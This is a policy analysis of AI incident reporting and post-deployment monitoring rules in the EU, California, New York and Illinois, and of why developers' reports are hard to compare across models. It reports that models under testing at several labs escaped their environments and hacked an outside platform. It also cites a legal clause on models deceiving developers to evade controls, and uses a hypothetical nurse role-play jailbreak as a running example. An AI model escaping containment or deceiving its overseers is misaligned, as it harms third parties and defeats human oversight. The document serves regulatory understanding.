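# Can regulators detect systemic AI risks from incompatible monitoring reports?

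## Who reports what about deployed AI systems

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection and analysis of data on an AI system after its release. EU law calls this post-market monitoring. Developers do most of it because they hold the logs, and legislators in the European Union and several US states have begun to require them to report some of their findings to a public authority. A monitoring report is any account of a deployed system's behaviour that a developer sends to such an authority, whether every quarter or after a single bad event. Developers still largely decide for themselves what to monitor, what to count and what to call it. The authority may want to know whether the same problem is occurring in several places at once, which no single developer can tell it.

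Suppose three companies run chat assistants and report to the same authority. In one quarter, company A reports 40 confirmed "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), up from 31. Company B reports that complaints about "harmful medical advice" rose by 9 per cent. Company C reports that its filters flagged "role-play misuse" in 0.020 per cent of conversations, up from 0.017. None of these figures would cause alarm. All three increases could come from one prompt shared on forums that has the assistant play a nurse and read out lethal doses. They could also have separate causes, for example if A hired more reviewers, a newspaper article prompted B's customers to complain, and C changed its filter. The authority can't tell from the reports as written whether it has one problem, three or none.

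An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases often draw the line between the two elsewhere. A signal is a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but far from proof. If the authority noticed that all three rises began in the same week, it would have a signal, but someone would still have to find the prompt.

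"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In the EU AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and a single model can pose such a risk. In looser policy discussions, it means a problem that runs through a whole system of firms or products. A plainer name for this wider sense is "cross-model pattern", meaning a failure or misuse that becomes visible only when someone compares data on several models. The nurse script, if it exists, is a cross-model pattern, but it is not necessarily a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

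Some people would leave monitoring to developers, some would impose common reporting rules, and others would have regulators gather comparable evidence themselves. The choice depends a good deal on how incompatible the reports are and on what the law requires developers to submit.

### Four ways in which reports fail to match

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing rules and proposals for defining, classifying, monitoring and reporting AI incidents, and finds inconsistencies at every stage. These inconsistencies can affect what companies count as incidents, how they classify them and how they look for them. Reports are also hard to compare if companies use different denominators to calculate incident rates.

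Reports can differ in what counts as an event. One company may count every successful jailbreak, whether or not anyone was harmed, while another counts customer complaints. Companies that agree on a definition can still reach different totals. If a faulty update gives 500 users the same wrong dose, a company that counts causes reports one incident, while a company that counts victims reports 500. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled when a single incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

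Companies can label the same event differently. The nurse script is a jailbreak, dangerous medical advice and an abuse of role-play, so a company could correctly file it under any of the three. Some taxonomies (fixed sets of categories) sort incidents by why the system failed, and others by what harm followed. Sidhu and colleagues argue that differing labels are not much of a problem because a database can attach several to one event, whereas conflicting definitions cause real friction because they determine legal duties. That seems right as long as the authority also receives a description full enough to relabel the case.

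Then there is the method of looking. A company that runs an automatic classifier over every conversation will find more trouble than one that waits for complaints, even if their models are equally bad. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Take two such services with identical faults, give only one of them a working complaints desk, and their counts could end up more than a third apart. (Those were production incidents in cloud services, so the share for jailbreaks or bad advice may be quite different.)

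Finally, reports can differ in their denominator, the figure a company divides its count by. The authority needs a denominator that measures exposure, meaning the amount of use, or the number of people or decisions, in which the harm could have occurred. Company A gave no denominator. Its jailbreaks rose by 29 per cent, from 31 to 40, but if use of its assistant grew by 40 per cent over the same quarter, the rate of jailbreaks fell.

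Fixing one mismatch helps little if the others remain. Even if all three companies adopted the label "jailbreak", A would still count confirmed cases, B would count complaints, and C would count flagged conversations.

### What the law makes developers report

The EU AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Providers are, broadly, the companies that develop the systems and market them under their own name. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The clause sets no deadline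 in days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance.

In the United States, state laws impose the reporting duties. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the law's reporting section). New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident but sets a shorter deadline. Illinois adopted a similar law in mid-2026, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares all three.

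| Duty | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Must harm have happened? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | A failure that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, though a breach of rights law counts as the harm | From 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (systems in products) |
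| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of incident | Usually; a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Yes; the AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury, to any appropriate authority | In three clauses out of four | Since January 2026 |
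| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | California's definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Act | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ); 24 hours for imminent danger | Broadly as in California | Enacted mid-2026 |

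KPMG gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives it as 15 days. The 72-hour figure is more likely to be correct because KPMG updated its comparison in August 2026, after the law was enacted, while the CSIS analysis covers events only through June.

Article 73, the largest duty in the table, does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026, but on 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, according to a summary by Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova of the law firm Sorainen. For now, the Act requires reports only on general-purpose models. Enforcement procedures for these models are further along. On 20 July the Commission adopted procedural rules for its investigations, which provide for access to models through their programming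 interfaces and, where necessary, to source code.

The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished, although the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for it. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September 2025 with the notice *AI Act* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the text as a draft in August 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says a developer must report whenever it "reasonably believe[s]" that an incident has occurred, so it need not be certain. New York uses California's definition of an incident.

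### How much has to go wrong first

California's definition has four clauses. The first covers someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or altering or copying them, when this "results in death or bodily injury". The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and the third covers a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Only the fourth covers an event before anyone is hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Sidhu and colleagues point out that whether a pre-harm event is reportable at all depends on a clause like this.

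According to KPMG's summary, "catastrophic" means death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement is a problem for anyone looking for patterns across models. For example, if a jailbreak helped with 40,000 small frauds across five companies' models, on a plain reading those frauds would not count as catastrophic, however large the total damage, because each one is far below the threshold.

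The Code of Practice covers events at an earlier stage. Its five-day category includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one is killed or injured. If someone copies a company's weights and no harm follows, the company should tell the EU within five days but need not tell California. The Code covers near misses only as background to a serious incident. A report should include patterns the provider has noticed that plausibly connect to the event, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A series of near misses that doesn't lead to a serious incident does not have to be reported.

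The EU's rules also cover more models than California's. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the models whose developers must report to the AI Office fall outside California's reporting requirement. California encourages developers to report on smaller models but does not require it.

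Article 73's causal threshold for reporting probably matters more for finding patterns than any deadline. A provider reports once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a failure is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes also count, such as a misread scan that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. But each provider applies the test only to its own cases. Ten companies with three ambiguous cases each might reasonably conclude that nothing ties their systems to the harm, so no one would see all thirty cases, which would look suspicious together.

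The draft similarly narrows the fundamental-rights trigger. A provider would have to report a breach only if it seriously affected rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and did so "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action, which is a fair worry for an office with a handful of staff. But the threshold conflicts with the draft's first stated aim for the reporting duty, an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". If twenty vendors' hiring tools each wrongly rejected a few dozen applicants of the same sort, the combined infringement might well be large-scale, but no single tool's would be, and no vendor would know about the pattern.

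In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of this triggered a report under SB 53, California's AI safety law, and OpenAI made its own incident public, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state's position was that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned from company announcements that three companies had had the same kind of failure in the same few weeks, which is a clear cross-model pattern.

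These models were being tested and had not yet been released, so the episode is a borderline case of post-deployment monitoring, but the gap in the law is real. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for an amendment to cover models in training and evaluation. It would apply only to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. On 18 November the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These are proposals, and the statute has not changed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, includes the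 triage of incident information among the design choices California still has to make.

### Where a report goes after it arrives

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's findings, in which the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The form it prescribed has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The insurance publisher IRMI gives the same list for New York. Two of the items are free text. Neither list includes a category, a method of detection or any measure of exposure, so three of the four mismatches can remain in reports that follow the form, and the shared definition only partly resolves the other.

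Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal for the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

All of this is confidential, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may choose to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list includes no foreign regulator, and "state agencies" in a Californian statute most naturally means California's own, so it is doubtful that the office could use this clause to send a report to its counterpart in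 New York, let alone to regulators in Brussels. New York seems more open. The state senate's account mentions wider access to incident reports than in California, and KPMG lists exemptions from public records law for California and Illinois but none for New York.

Some reports may never reach the Office of Emergency Services. When the danger is imminent, the developer's 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority, which may be the police. The office may also designate federal rules as equivalent to SB 53, and a developer that chooses to follow them complies with the state law even if they don't require a report to California. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but two developers with the same problem could lawfully report it to different governments.

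The EU has a better starting point, since Article 73 obliges national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so the Commission should eventually receive both kinds of report. But where a sector already has an equivalent reporting regime, or the AI is part of a medical device, Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, and all other incidents are reported to the sector's own regulator instead. The same underlying model might misread hospital scans, misjudge bank payments and misroute power on a grid, and the reports would go to three different bodies, each with its own definition of an incident. The Commission has promised to explain later how these regimes fit together. The draft guidance covers what the Commission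 itself will do with the notifications in a single line of notes: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

It is hard to tell how many reports have arrived so far, because Cal OES gives no count on its portal page. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, which may be the first public indication of how many there are. Illinois starts its own series of reports in 2029. CalMatters notes that because California's reports will be anonymized, the public will not learn which models were involved. A researcher trying to match a Californian incident with a European one would have little information to use beyond the date, which the report may also omit.

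## The case for letting developers design their own monitoring

One response to incompatible reports is to accept them. The law would set out what a developer's monitoring has to achieve, and the developer would decide which logs to keep, which events to count and which tools to use. Supporters of this arrangement can agree that an authority would like comparable figures, but argue that imposing a uniform scheme now would make each company's monitoring worse, and that comparable data is of little use to an authority if the data is bad.

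### Why one plan may not suit every system

In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), the Brussels technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE objected to a uniform EU template for monitoring plans. It wanted providers to design plans "adapted to the technical and business context in which their systems operate".

AI products differ enough to make this argument persuasive. The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants may need months of results to notice that it rejects one group too often. A chat assistant can tell someone a lethal drug dose in a single reply, so its developer needs filters that work in seconds. If both companies had to run the same checks at the same intervals, at least one would have checks that don't suit its product. The AI Act already partly allows for these differences. Its current text, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires a provider's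 monitoring to be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies" and to the system's risks.

Developers also know things about their systems that no reporting form would cover. Company C's engineers would know at once whether a changed filter explained their rise in flagged conversations. Outsiders cannot see some evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers, if the company hides it from users. But Sidhu and colleagues note that cloud providers, partner companies or customers who build on the model may hold signs of trouble, and that the developer may never hear of a thinly spread harm unless the people affected complain. A developer may therefore be a rather poor judge of its model's effects, even if it is the best judge of how the model behaves.

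Standards set early can preserve mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI techniques and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". An authority could revise the categories, but each revision breaks the comparability over time that the categories were supposed to provide.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is similarly cautious about prescribing methods. In its recitals, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories accept that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that a provider deserves credit if it gets equal or better results more efficiently by "alternative means". The chairs who led the drafting wanted regular revisions, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. So a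 rule need not be permanent, but if categories changed every two years, an authority could track only very short trends.

Privacy is a more concrete worry. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator wants the user's inputs, the model's outputs, and the model's version and settings. With a chat assistant, those inputs may include somebody's medical history. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't reliably protect people, because researchers have shown that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. A company that keeps only what it needs for its own product exposes less than one that has to fill every field of a common log. DIGITALEUROPE raised a related objection to the EU's register of high-risk systems, which it called "an intelligence source for malicious actors". A central archive of logs would be a much richer target, because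 it would contain conversations, while the register only describes systems. This is a good argument against collecting detailed logs, but a weak one against collecting totals, since a report of 40 confirmed jailbreaks in a quarter identifies nobody.

A fixed metric also gives companies a target to game. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control, and people now apply the point to targets of every kind. If an authority ranked chat assistants by the share of conversations that their filters flag, a company could improve its rank by making its filter less sensitive, without making the assistant any safer. It could defend the change by pointing out that Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating detection thresholds regularly and after major changes. But a company that chooses its own metric can also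 game it, by picking one that makes it look good and dropping it when it no longer does. An outsider might find this harder to spot than a changed threshold.

### How the EU gave up its binding template

The EU first planned to standardize monitoring plans. Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to monitor it according to a written plan. The original text required the Commission to adopt an implementing act (a binding set of detailed rules) with a template for that plan by February 2026. The template would have covered plans, not the reports of what monitoring found, so it would not by itself have made companies' counts comparable. But it might have let an authority look in the same place in every file to see what each company was watching for.

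The European Commission proposed to drop the binding template on 19 November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that the EU should adopt harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary", and added that providers would gain the flexibility to set up monitoring "tailored to their organisation". DIGITALEUROPE had asked for tailored plans five months earlier. The resemblance doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, because the Commission was hearing from many others, including through the 513 responses to its call for evidence that autumn.

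The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options that an assessment could usefully compare. That is hard to accept for this amendment, because a binding template and a voluntary one are two policy options, and the Commission could have compared how much an authority would learn under each.

The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains comments from 21 governments, some of which had reservations about the package. Denmark broadly supported the text but objected that the EU was postponing its guidance along with the rules, and wanted the guidance out at least six months before the high-risk rules apply. Estonia asked the drafters to specify the "certain implementation challenges" that a recital cited to justify the amendments. Portugal's comment on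 AI literacy came closest to the problem of comparability. It warned that leaving literacy measures entirely to member states could produce "divergent literacy standards", and asked for common minimum elements. One could argue for common minimum elements in monitoring plans on the same grounds.

The February deadline passed during the negotiations. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It requires the Commission to adopt guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template is "voluntary", according to recital 41 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the recital in its proposal, the Commission had promised guidance without mentioning a template, so the negotiators seem to have restored the template without its legal force. They also brought the deadline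 forward from 2 December 2027, the day the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply. If the Commission meets the new date, providers of those systems will have three months to use the guidance before the rules apply, half of what Denmark wanted.

Sources differ on whether Article 72 already applies. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from 2 August 2026. That seems formally right, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and both articles are in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so in practice the duties in both articles probably won't cover any systems before December 2027.

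Even in its original form, Article 72 was meant to help each provider check whether its own system still complied with the Act, not to find patterns across models. The provider must also analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", but a jailbreak that works separately on five companies' models involves no interaction between them.

### What the Code of Practice leaves open

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk a similar freedom by setting aims for their monitoring. A company that signs the Code commits to gathering information that helps it judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether it needs to update its Model Report, the safety file it sends to the AI Office. It also commits to making its best efforts to gather information for estimating when its future models will reach higher levels of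 risk.

The measure then lists eleven example methods, which the company must take into account but need not use. Five rely on information from outsiders: user feedback, reporting channels (which may be anonymous), incident forms, bug bounties (payments to people who find faults) and regular talks with affected groups. In four others, the company gathers the information itself: it can search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use; analyse logs in ways that protect privacy; track breaches of its usage rules; or examine things only it can see, such as hidden reasoning. The remaining two are community-run evaluations with public leaderboards, and support for outside scientific research. A separate part of the measure gives independent evaluators access to the models.

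If the three companies with the nurse script had signed the Code, A might watch forums and find the script. B might collect feedback and receive angry messages about doses, while C might analyse its logs and see a rise in role-play. Each would be using a method listed in the Code, and the AI Office would receive a prompt from A, complaints from B and a percentage from C.

The Code is just as flexible about how companies express their conclusions. Under Measure 3.4, a company may estimate a systemic risk as a score such as "moderate", a position on a grid of probability and impact, or a numerical range. The measure contains no rule for converting one form into another. Two companies could therefore study the same danger, both follow the Code, and give the AI Office estimates that it can't rank.

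### What eleven developers say they do

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a survey of the safety and security frameworks that eleven AI developers have made public. For each of eight practices, they recorded whether the framework described it explicitly, mentioned it only vaguely or left it out. The table shows their results for three companies and how many of the eleven frameworks describe each practice explicitly.

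| Practice | Microsoft | xAI | Meta | Explicit, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Explicit | No mention | No mention | 6 |
| Bug bounties | Explicit | Vague | Vague | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | Explicit | Explicit | No mention | 7 |
| Monitoring of outputs | Explicit | Explicit | Vague | 6 |
| Staff escalation and whistle-blowing | Vague | Explicit | No mention | 4 |
| Incident response | Explicit | Vague | No mention | 5 |
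| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Vague | Explicit | Vague | 5 |
| Downstream attribution (tracing outputs back to a model) | Explicit | No mention | No mention | 2 |

No practice is explicit in all eleven frameworks. Microsoft describes channels for user feedback, filters on inputs and outputs, and software that detects jailbreak patterns. xAI describes real-time monitoring with automatic alerts, but the survey found no channel for users to report problems. If both companies work as their documents suggest, Microsoft is more likely than xAI to record a harm that the filters miss. Meta's framework mainly covers risk assessment before release. All three companies offer general-purpose chat assistants, so product differences can't easily explain a gap this wide.

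The survey covers only public documents, as Sidhu and colleagues stress, and internal practice may be quite different. Meta, for example, may do a great deal of monitoring that isn't in its framework. The coding also involved some judgement. The table lists Magic, an AI developer, as having bug bounties, although its description mentions only a web form for reporting vulnerabilities. xAI is rated "vague" on bug bounties even though its description includes them.

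Two companies can also receive the same mark for different practices. NVIDIA and Microsoft are the only ones with explicit downstream attribution. NVIDIA watermarks what its models generate so that others can recognise it later. The closest thing Microsoft describes is a set of tools that customers can use to monitor the applications they build. An authority that knew only that both companies "do downstream attribution" would have little reason to expect comparable data from them.

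### Immature methods as an argument for both sides

The best evidence that monitoring methods are immature comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) concluded that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are "still nascent and scattered across the field".

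NIST's summary, *New Report*, divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its large-scale effects are. The problems differ by kind. For instance, researchers have done little work on detecting deceptive behaviour, and companies find it hard to piece together logs scattered across different infrastructure. Across all six, NIST found no trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools, and poor arrangements for sharing information. NIST lists whether companies should tailor monitoring to the use case as an open question, while DIGITALEUROPE treats it as settled.

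Supporters of developer-designed monitoring can reasonably argue that nobody should prescribe unvalidated methods. But Sidhu and colleagues describe much the same disorder and draw the opposite conclusion, that the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements is a significant gap. Rao and colleagues report that the practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Guidance is less than binding rules, and the EU's voluntary template may be roughly what the practitioners had in mind.

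The immaturity of monitoring methods seems a good reason not to dictate how a company detects jailbreaks, but a much weaker reason to let it not disclose how it does so. Company C's filter may be experimental, but C can still report the date it changed the filter.

### Comparing results without a common design

People who want developers to design their own monitoring still have to show that an authority could compare the results. Their best answer may be that there are few companies to compare. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, wrote that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A competent official can read 15 reports, even if their designs differ widely, and call the people who wrote them.

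That answer gets weaker as the number of models and providers grows. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. High-risk systems, which Article 72 covers, will probably have far more providers, spread across 27 countries with their own authorities.

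When the European Commission gave its reasons for dropping the binding template and DIGITALEUROPE asked for tailored plans, neither explained how an authority would compare results from differently designed monitoring plans.

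## The case for common reporting rules

Supporters of common reporting rules argue that an authority can learn from several companies at once only if each sends the same facts in the same form. In *AI Incidents*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) compared about a dozen databases and frameworks and found that none covered everything they thought an incident record needs. They want "federated" rules, under which a central body sets minimum requirements and each agency adapts them to its own sector.

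Without a common form, public AI incident databases record different information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, drew up 26 public fields for an incident record and checked them against the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Only five of the fields were in both: an ID, a title, a date, and the names of the deployer and the developer. Neither database had a field for the application's version, so a researcher could not use them to check whether a run of failures began with an update.

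The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common form for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should agree on a form before they set up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be "costly and inefficient", but it gives no figures for this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is more cautious and doesn't recommend one design for every case. It examines reporting in nine industries to work out when a given design is more or less appropriate.

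The European Commission has moved both towards and away from common rules. In September 2025, its *Targeted stakeholder consultation* presented a draft form for high-risk systems, meant to "harmonise the information that providers transmit" to authorities. On 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published another form, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Fifteen days later, it proposed to drop the binding template for monitoring plans. These positions are compatible because companies could monitor their systems in different ways and still fill in the same form, but their answers would then reflect those differences.

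### What each form would collect

The table compares the two EU forms with the OECD's criteria and CSET's components. The high-risk column draws on the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025) and a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues. The general-purpose column follows act legal's list of what providers must report.

| | EU draft form, high-risk systems | EU form, general-purpose models | OECD criteria | CSET components |
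|---|---|---|---|---|
| System identity | EU database ID, name, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved | Name, version and developer, all optional | System card, model card and datasheet (standard technical descriptions) |
| Dates | Start, end and detection | Start and end, or best estimates | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end, if applicable |
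| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause later | Chain of events; root-cause analysis later, with the inputs and outputs involved | How the system is related to the incident, from a list with room for text | Technical and other factors, recorded separately |
| Harm | Main types of harm and their severity | The resulting harm | Seven types and five levels of severity, plus "other" | The same seven types and seven severity factors |
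| People affected | Mainly users | The victim or affected group | Eight groups and a number, all optional | Who they were, whether they were users, and how many |
| Near misses | Outside the legal duty | Only patterns connected to a serious incident | Possible, as "hazards" | Mandatory |
| Links to other systems | Reports already made under other laws | No separate item | Interaction between several AI systems, optional | No separate item |
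| What an analyst could match | Failures of the same product version | Incidents with the same model and, later, the same prompt | Types and severity of harm; more if reporters fill in the optional fields | Harms and near misses by sector, cause and safeguards in place |

Sidhu and colleagues say the serial and batch numbers are in the general-purpose form, but these numbers are in the high-risk form. Their remarks on how the Commission handles dates, causes and users therefore probably describe the high-risk form too, and the table treats them that way.

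Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can meet this minimum without a date or the name of a model. If the three companies with the nurse script sent only the minimum, the authority would know who was reporting and might see "physical harm" listed in each report. It could not tell from the fixed fields that the problems began in the same week.

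These gaps are reasonable because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and the victim of a deepfake scam may have no idea which model produced the video. But a developer knows its model's version, and Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory. An authority that wants to find patterns should make more of them mandatory for developers. The OECD chose ten of its criteria because at least three of four existing frameworks already used them, then added 19 to fill gaps. This is a sensible way to find questions that people can answer, but it doesn't test which answers would reveal a shared fault.

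The EU's high-risk form has the most precise product details, but its system identification section has no field for the general-purpose model inside a product. Suppose twenty vendors build hiring tools on the same model, and a fault in that model makes all the tools reject qualified applicants. The authority would receive reports about twenty registered products, with no indication that they share a model unless the vendors happened to mention it in their descriptions. Adding a field for the model would let the authority link the reports.

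Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size", a component on CSET's list, as a full estimate of the people adversely affected. It therefore counts those harmed, not everyone who could have been, and doesn't give authorities the denominator they lack. The OECD's closest equivalent, "breadth of deployment", has four levels, from a pilot project to widespread use. A chat assistant with 2 million users in several countries and one with 500 million could both be "widespread", although 50 incidents would be a far higher rate for the smaller one.

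Even when two forms share a field, companies may enter different facts in it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define an incident's "end date". If company A blocks the nurse script on 3 March but the last person harmed by the script leaves hospital on 20 March, the company could reasonably enter either date. Forms therefore need definitions as well as matching labels.

### Near misses that arrive after the harm

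The general-purpose form, like the Code of Practice, covers near misses only as background to a serious incident. This information is even less useful because it can arrive late. According to act legal, the initial report contains seven items, none of which covers near-miss patterns. Updates follow every four weeks, but the full set of information is due only in the final report, within 60 days after the incident is resolved, so the AI Office might not learn about the warning signs until then.

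In the nurse example, suppose one of A's users takes the dose that the assistant read out and dies. A has to report the death, and its final report might mention the 40 jailbreaks it confirmed that quarter. The root-cause analysis should include the inputs, so the AI Office would eventually see the prompt. If nobody was seriously harmed through B's or C's assistant, neither company has to report anything. The AI Office would then have one detailed account and nothing to compare it with, unless it asked B and C whether they had seen the same prompt.

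Dixon and Frase would make near-miss reporting mandatory. They argue that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome, and can show what prevented the harm. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

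Dixon and Frase's definition of a near miss includes harm that somebody or something "intercepted", which could cover every conversation that a chat assistant's filter flags. Suppose company C handles 10 million conversations a quarter and its filter flags 0.020 per cent of them, or 2,000. If each counted as a near miss, C alone would have to file more than 20 reports a day. Dixon and Frase leave hazards (unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event) out of mandatory reporting, partly because too many reports would overwhelm the system, but their near-miss rule could have the same effect. For chat assistants, a regular total with a few full examples would probably be more useful than a form for every case. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, but treat near-miss reporting as a design choice, along with the threshold for mandatory reports and the use of voluntary channels.

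Even serious incidents are hard to count. The general-purpose form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, a gap that act legal criticises. An incident that stays open for three months might produce an initial report, two or three updates and a final report. Providers may also group several similar incidents into one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest. Because the number of reports can be higher or lower than the number of incidents, an authority that counted reports without reading them could easily see a false trend.

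### How much should be common?

People who favour common rules disagree about how much to standardise. The strictest form would require every company to answer every question. Agarwal and Nene's proposed record has 30 fields, including eight kinds of harm. Dixon and Frase want mandatory reports to include every component they propose, and suggest a shorter version for members of the public.

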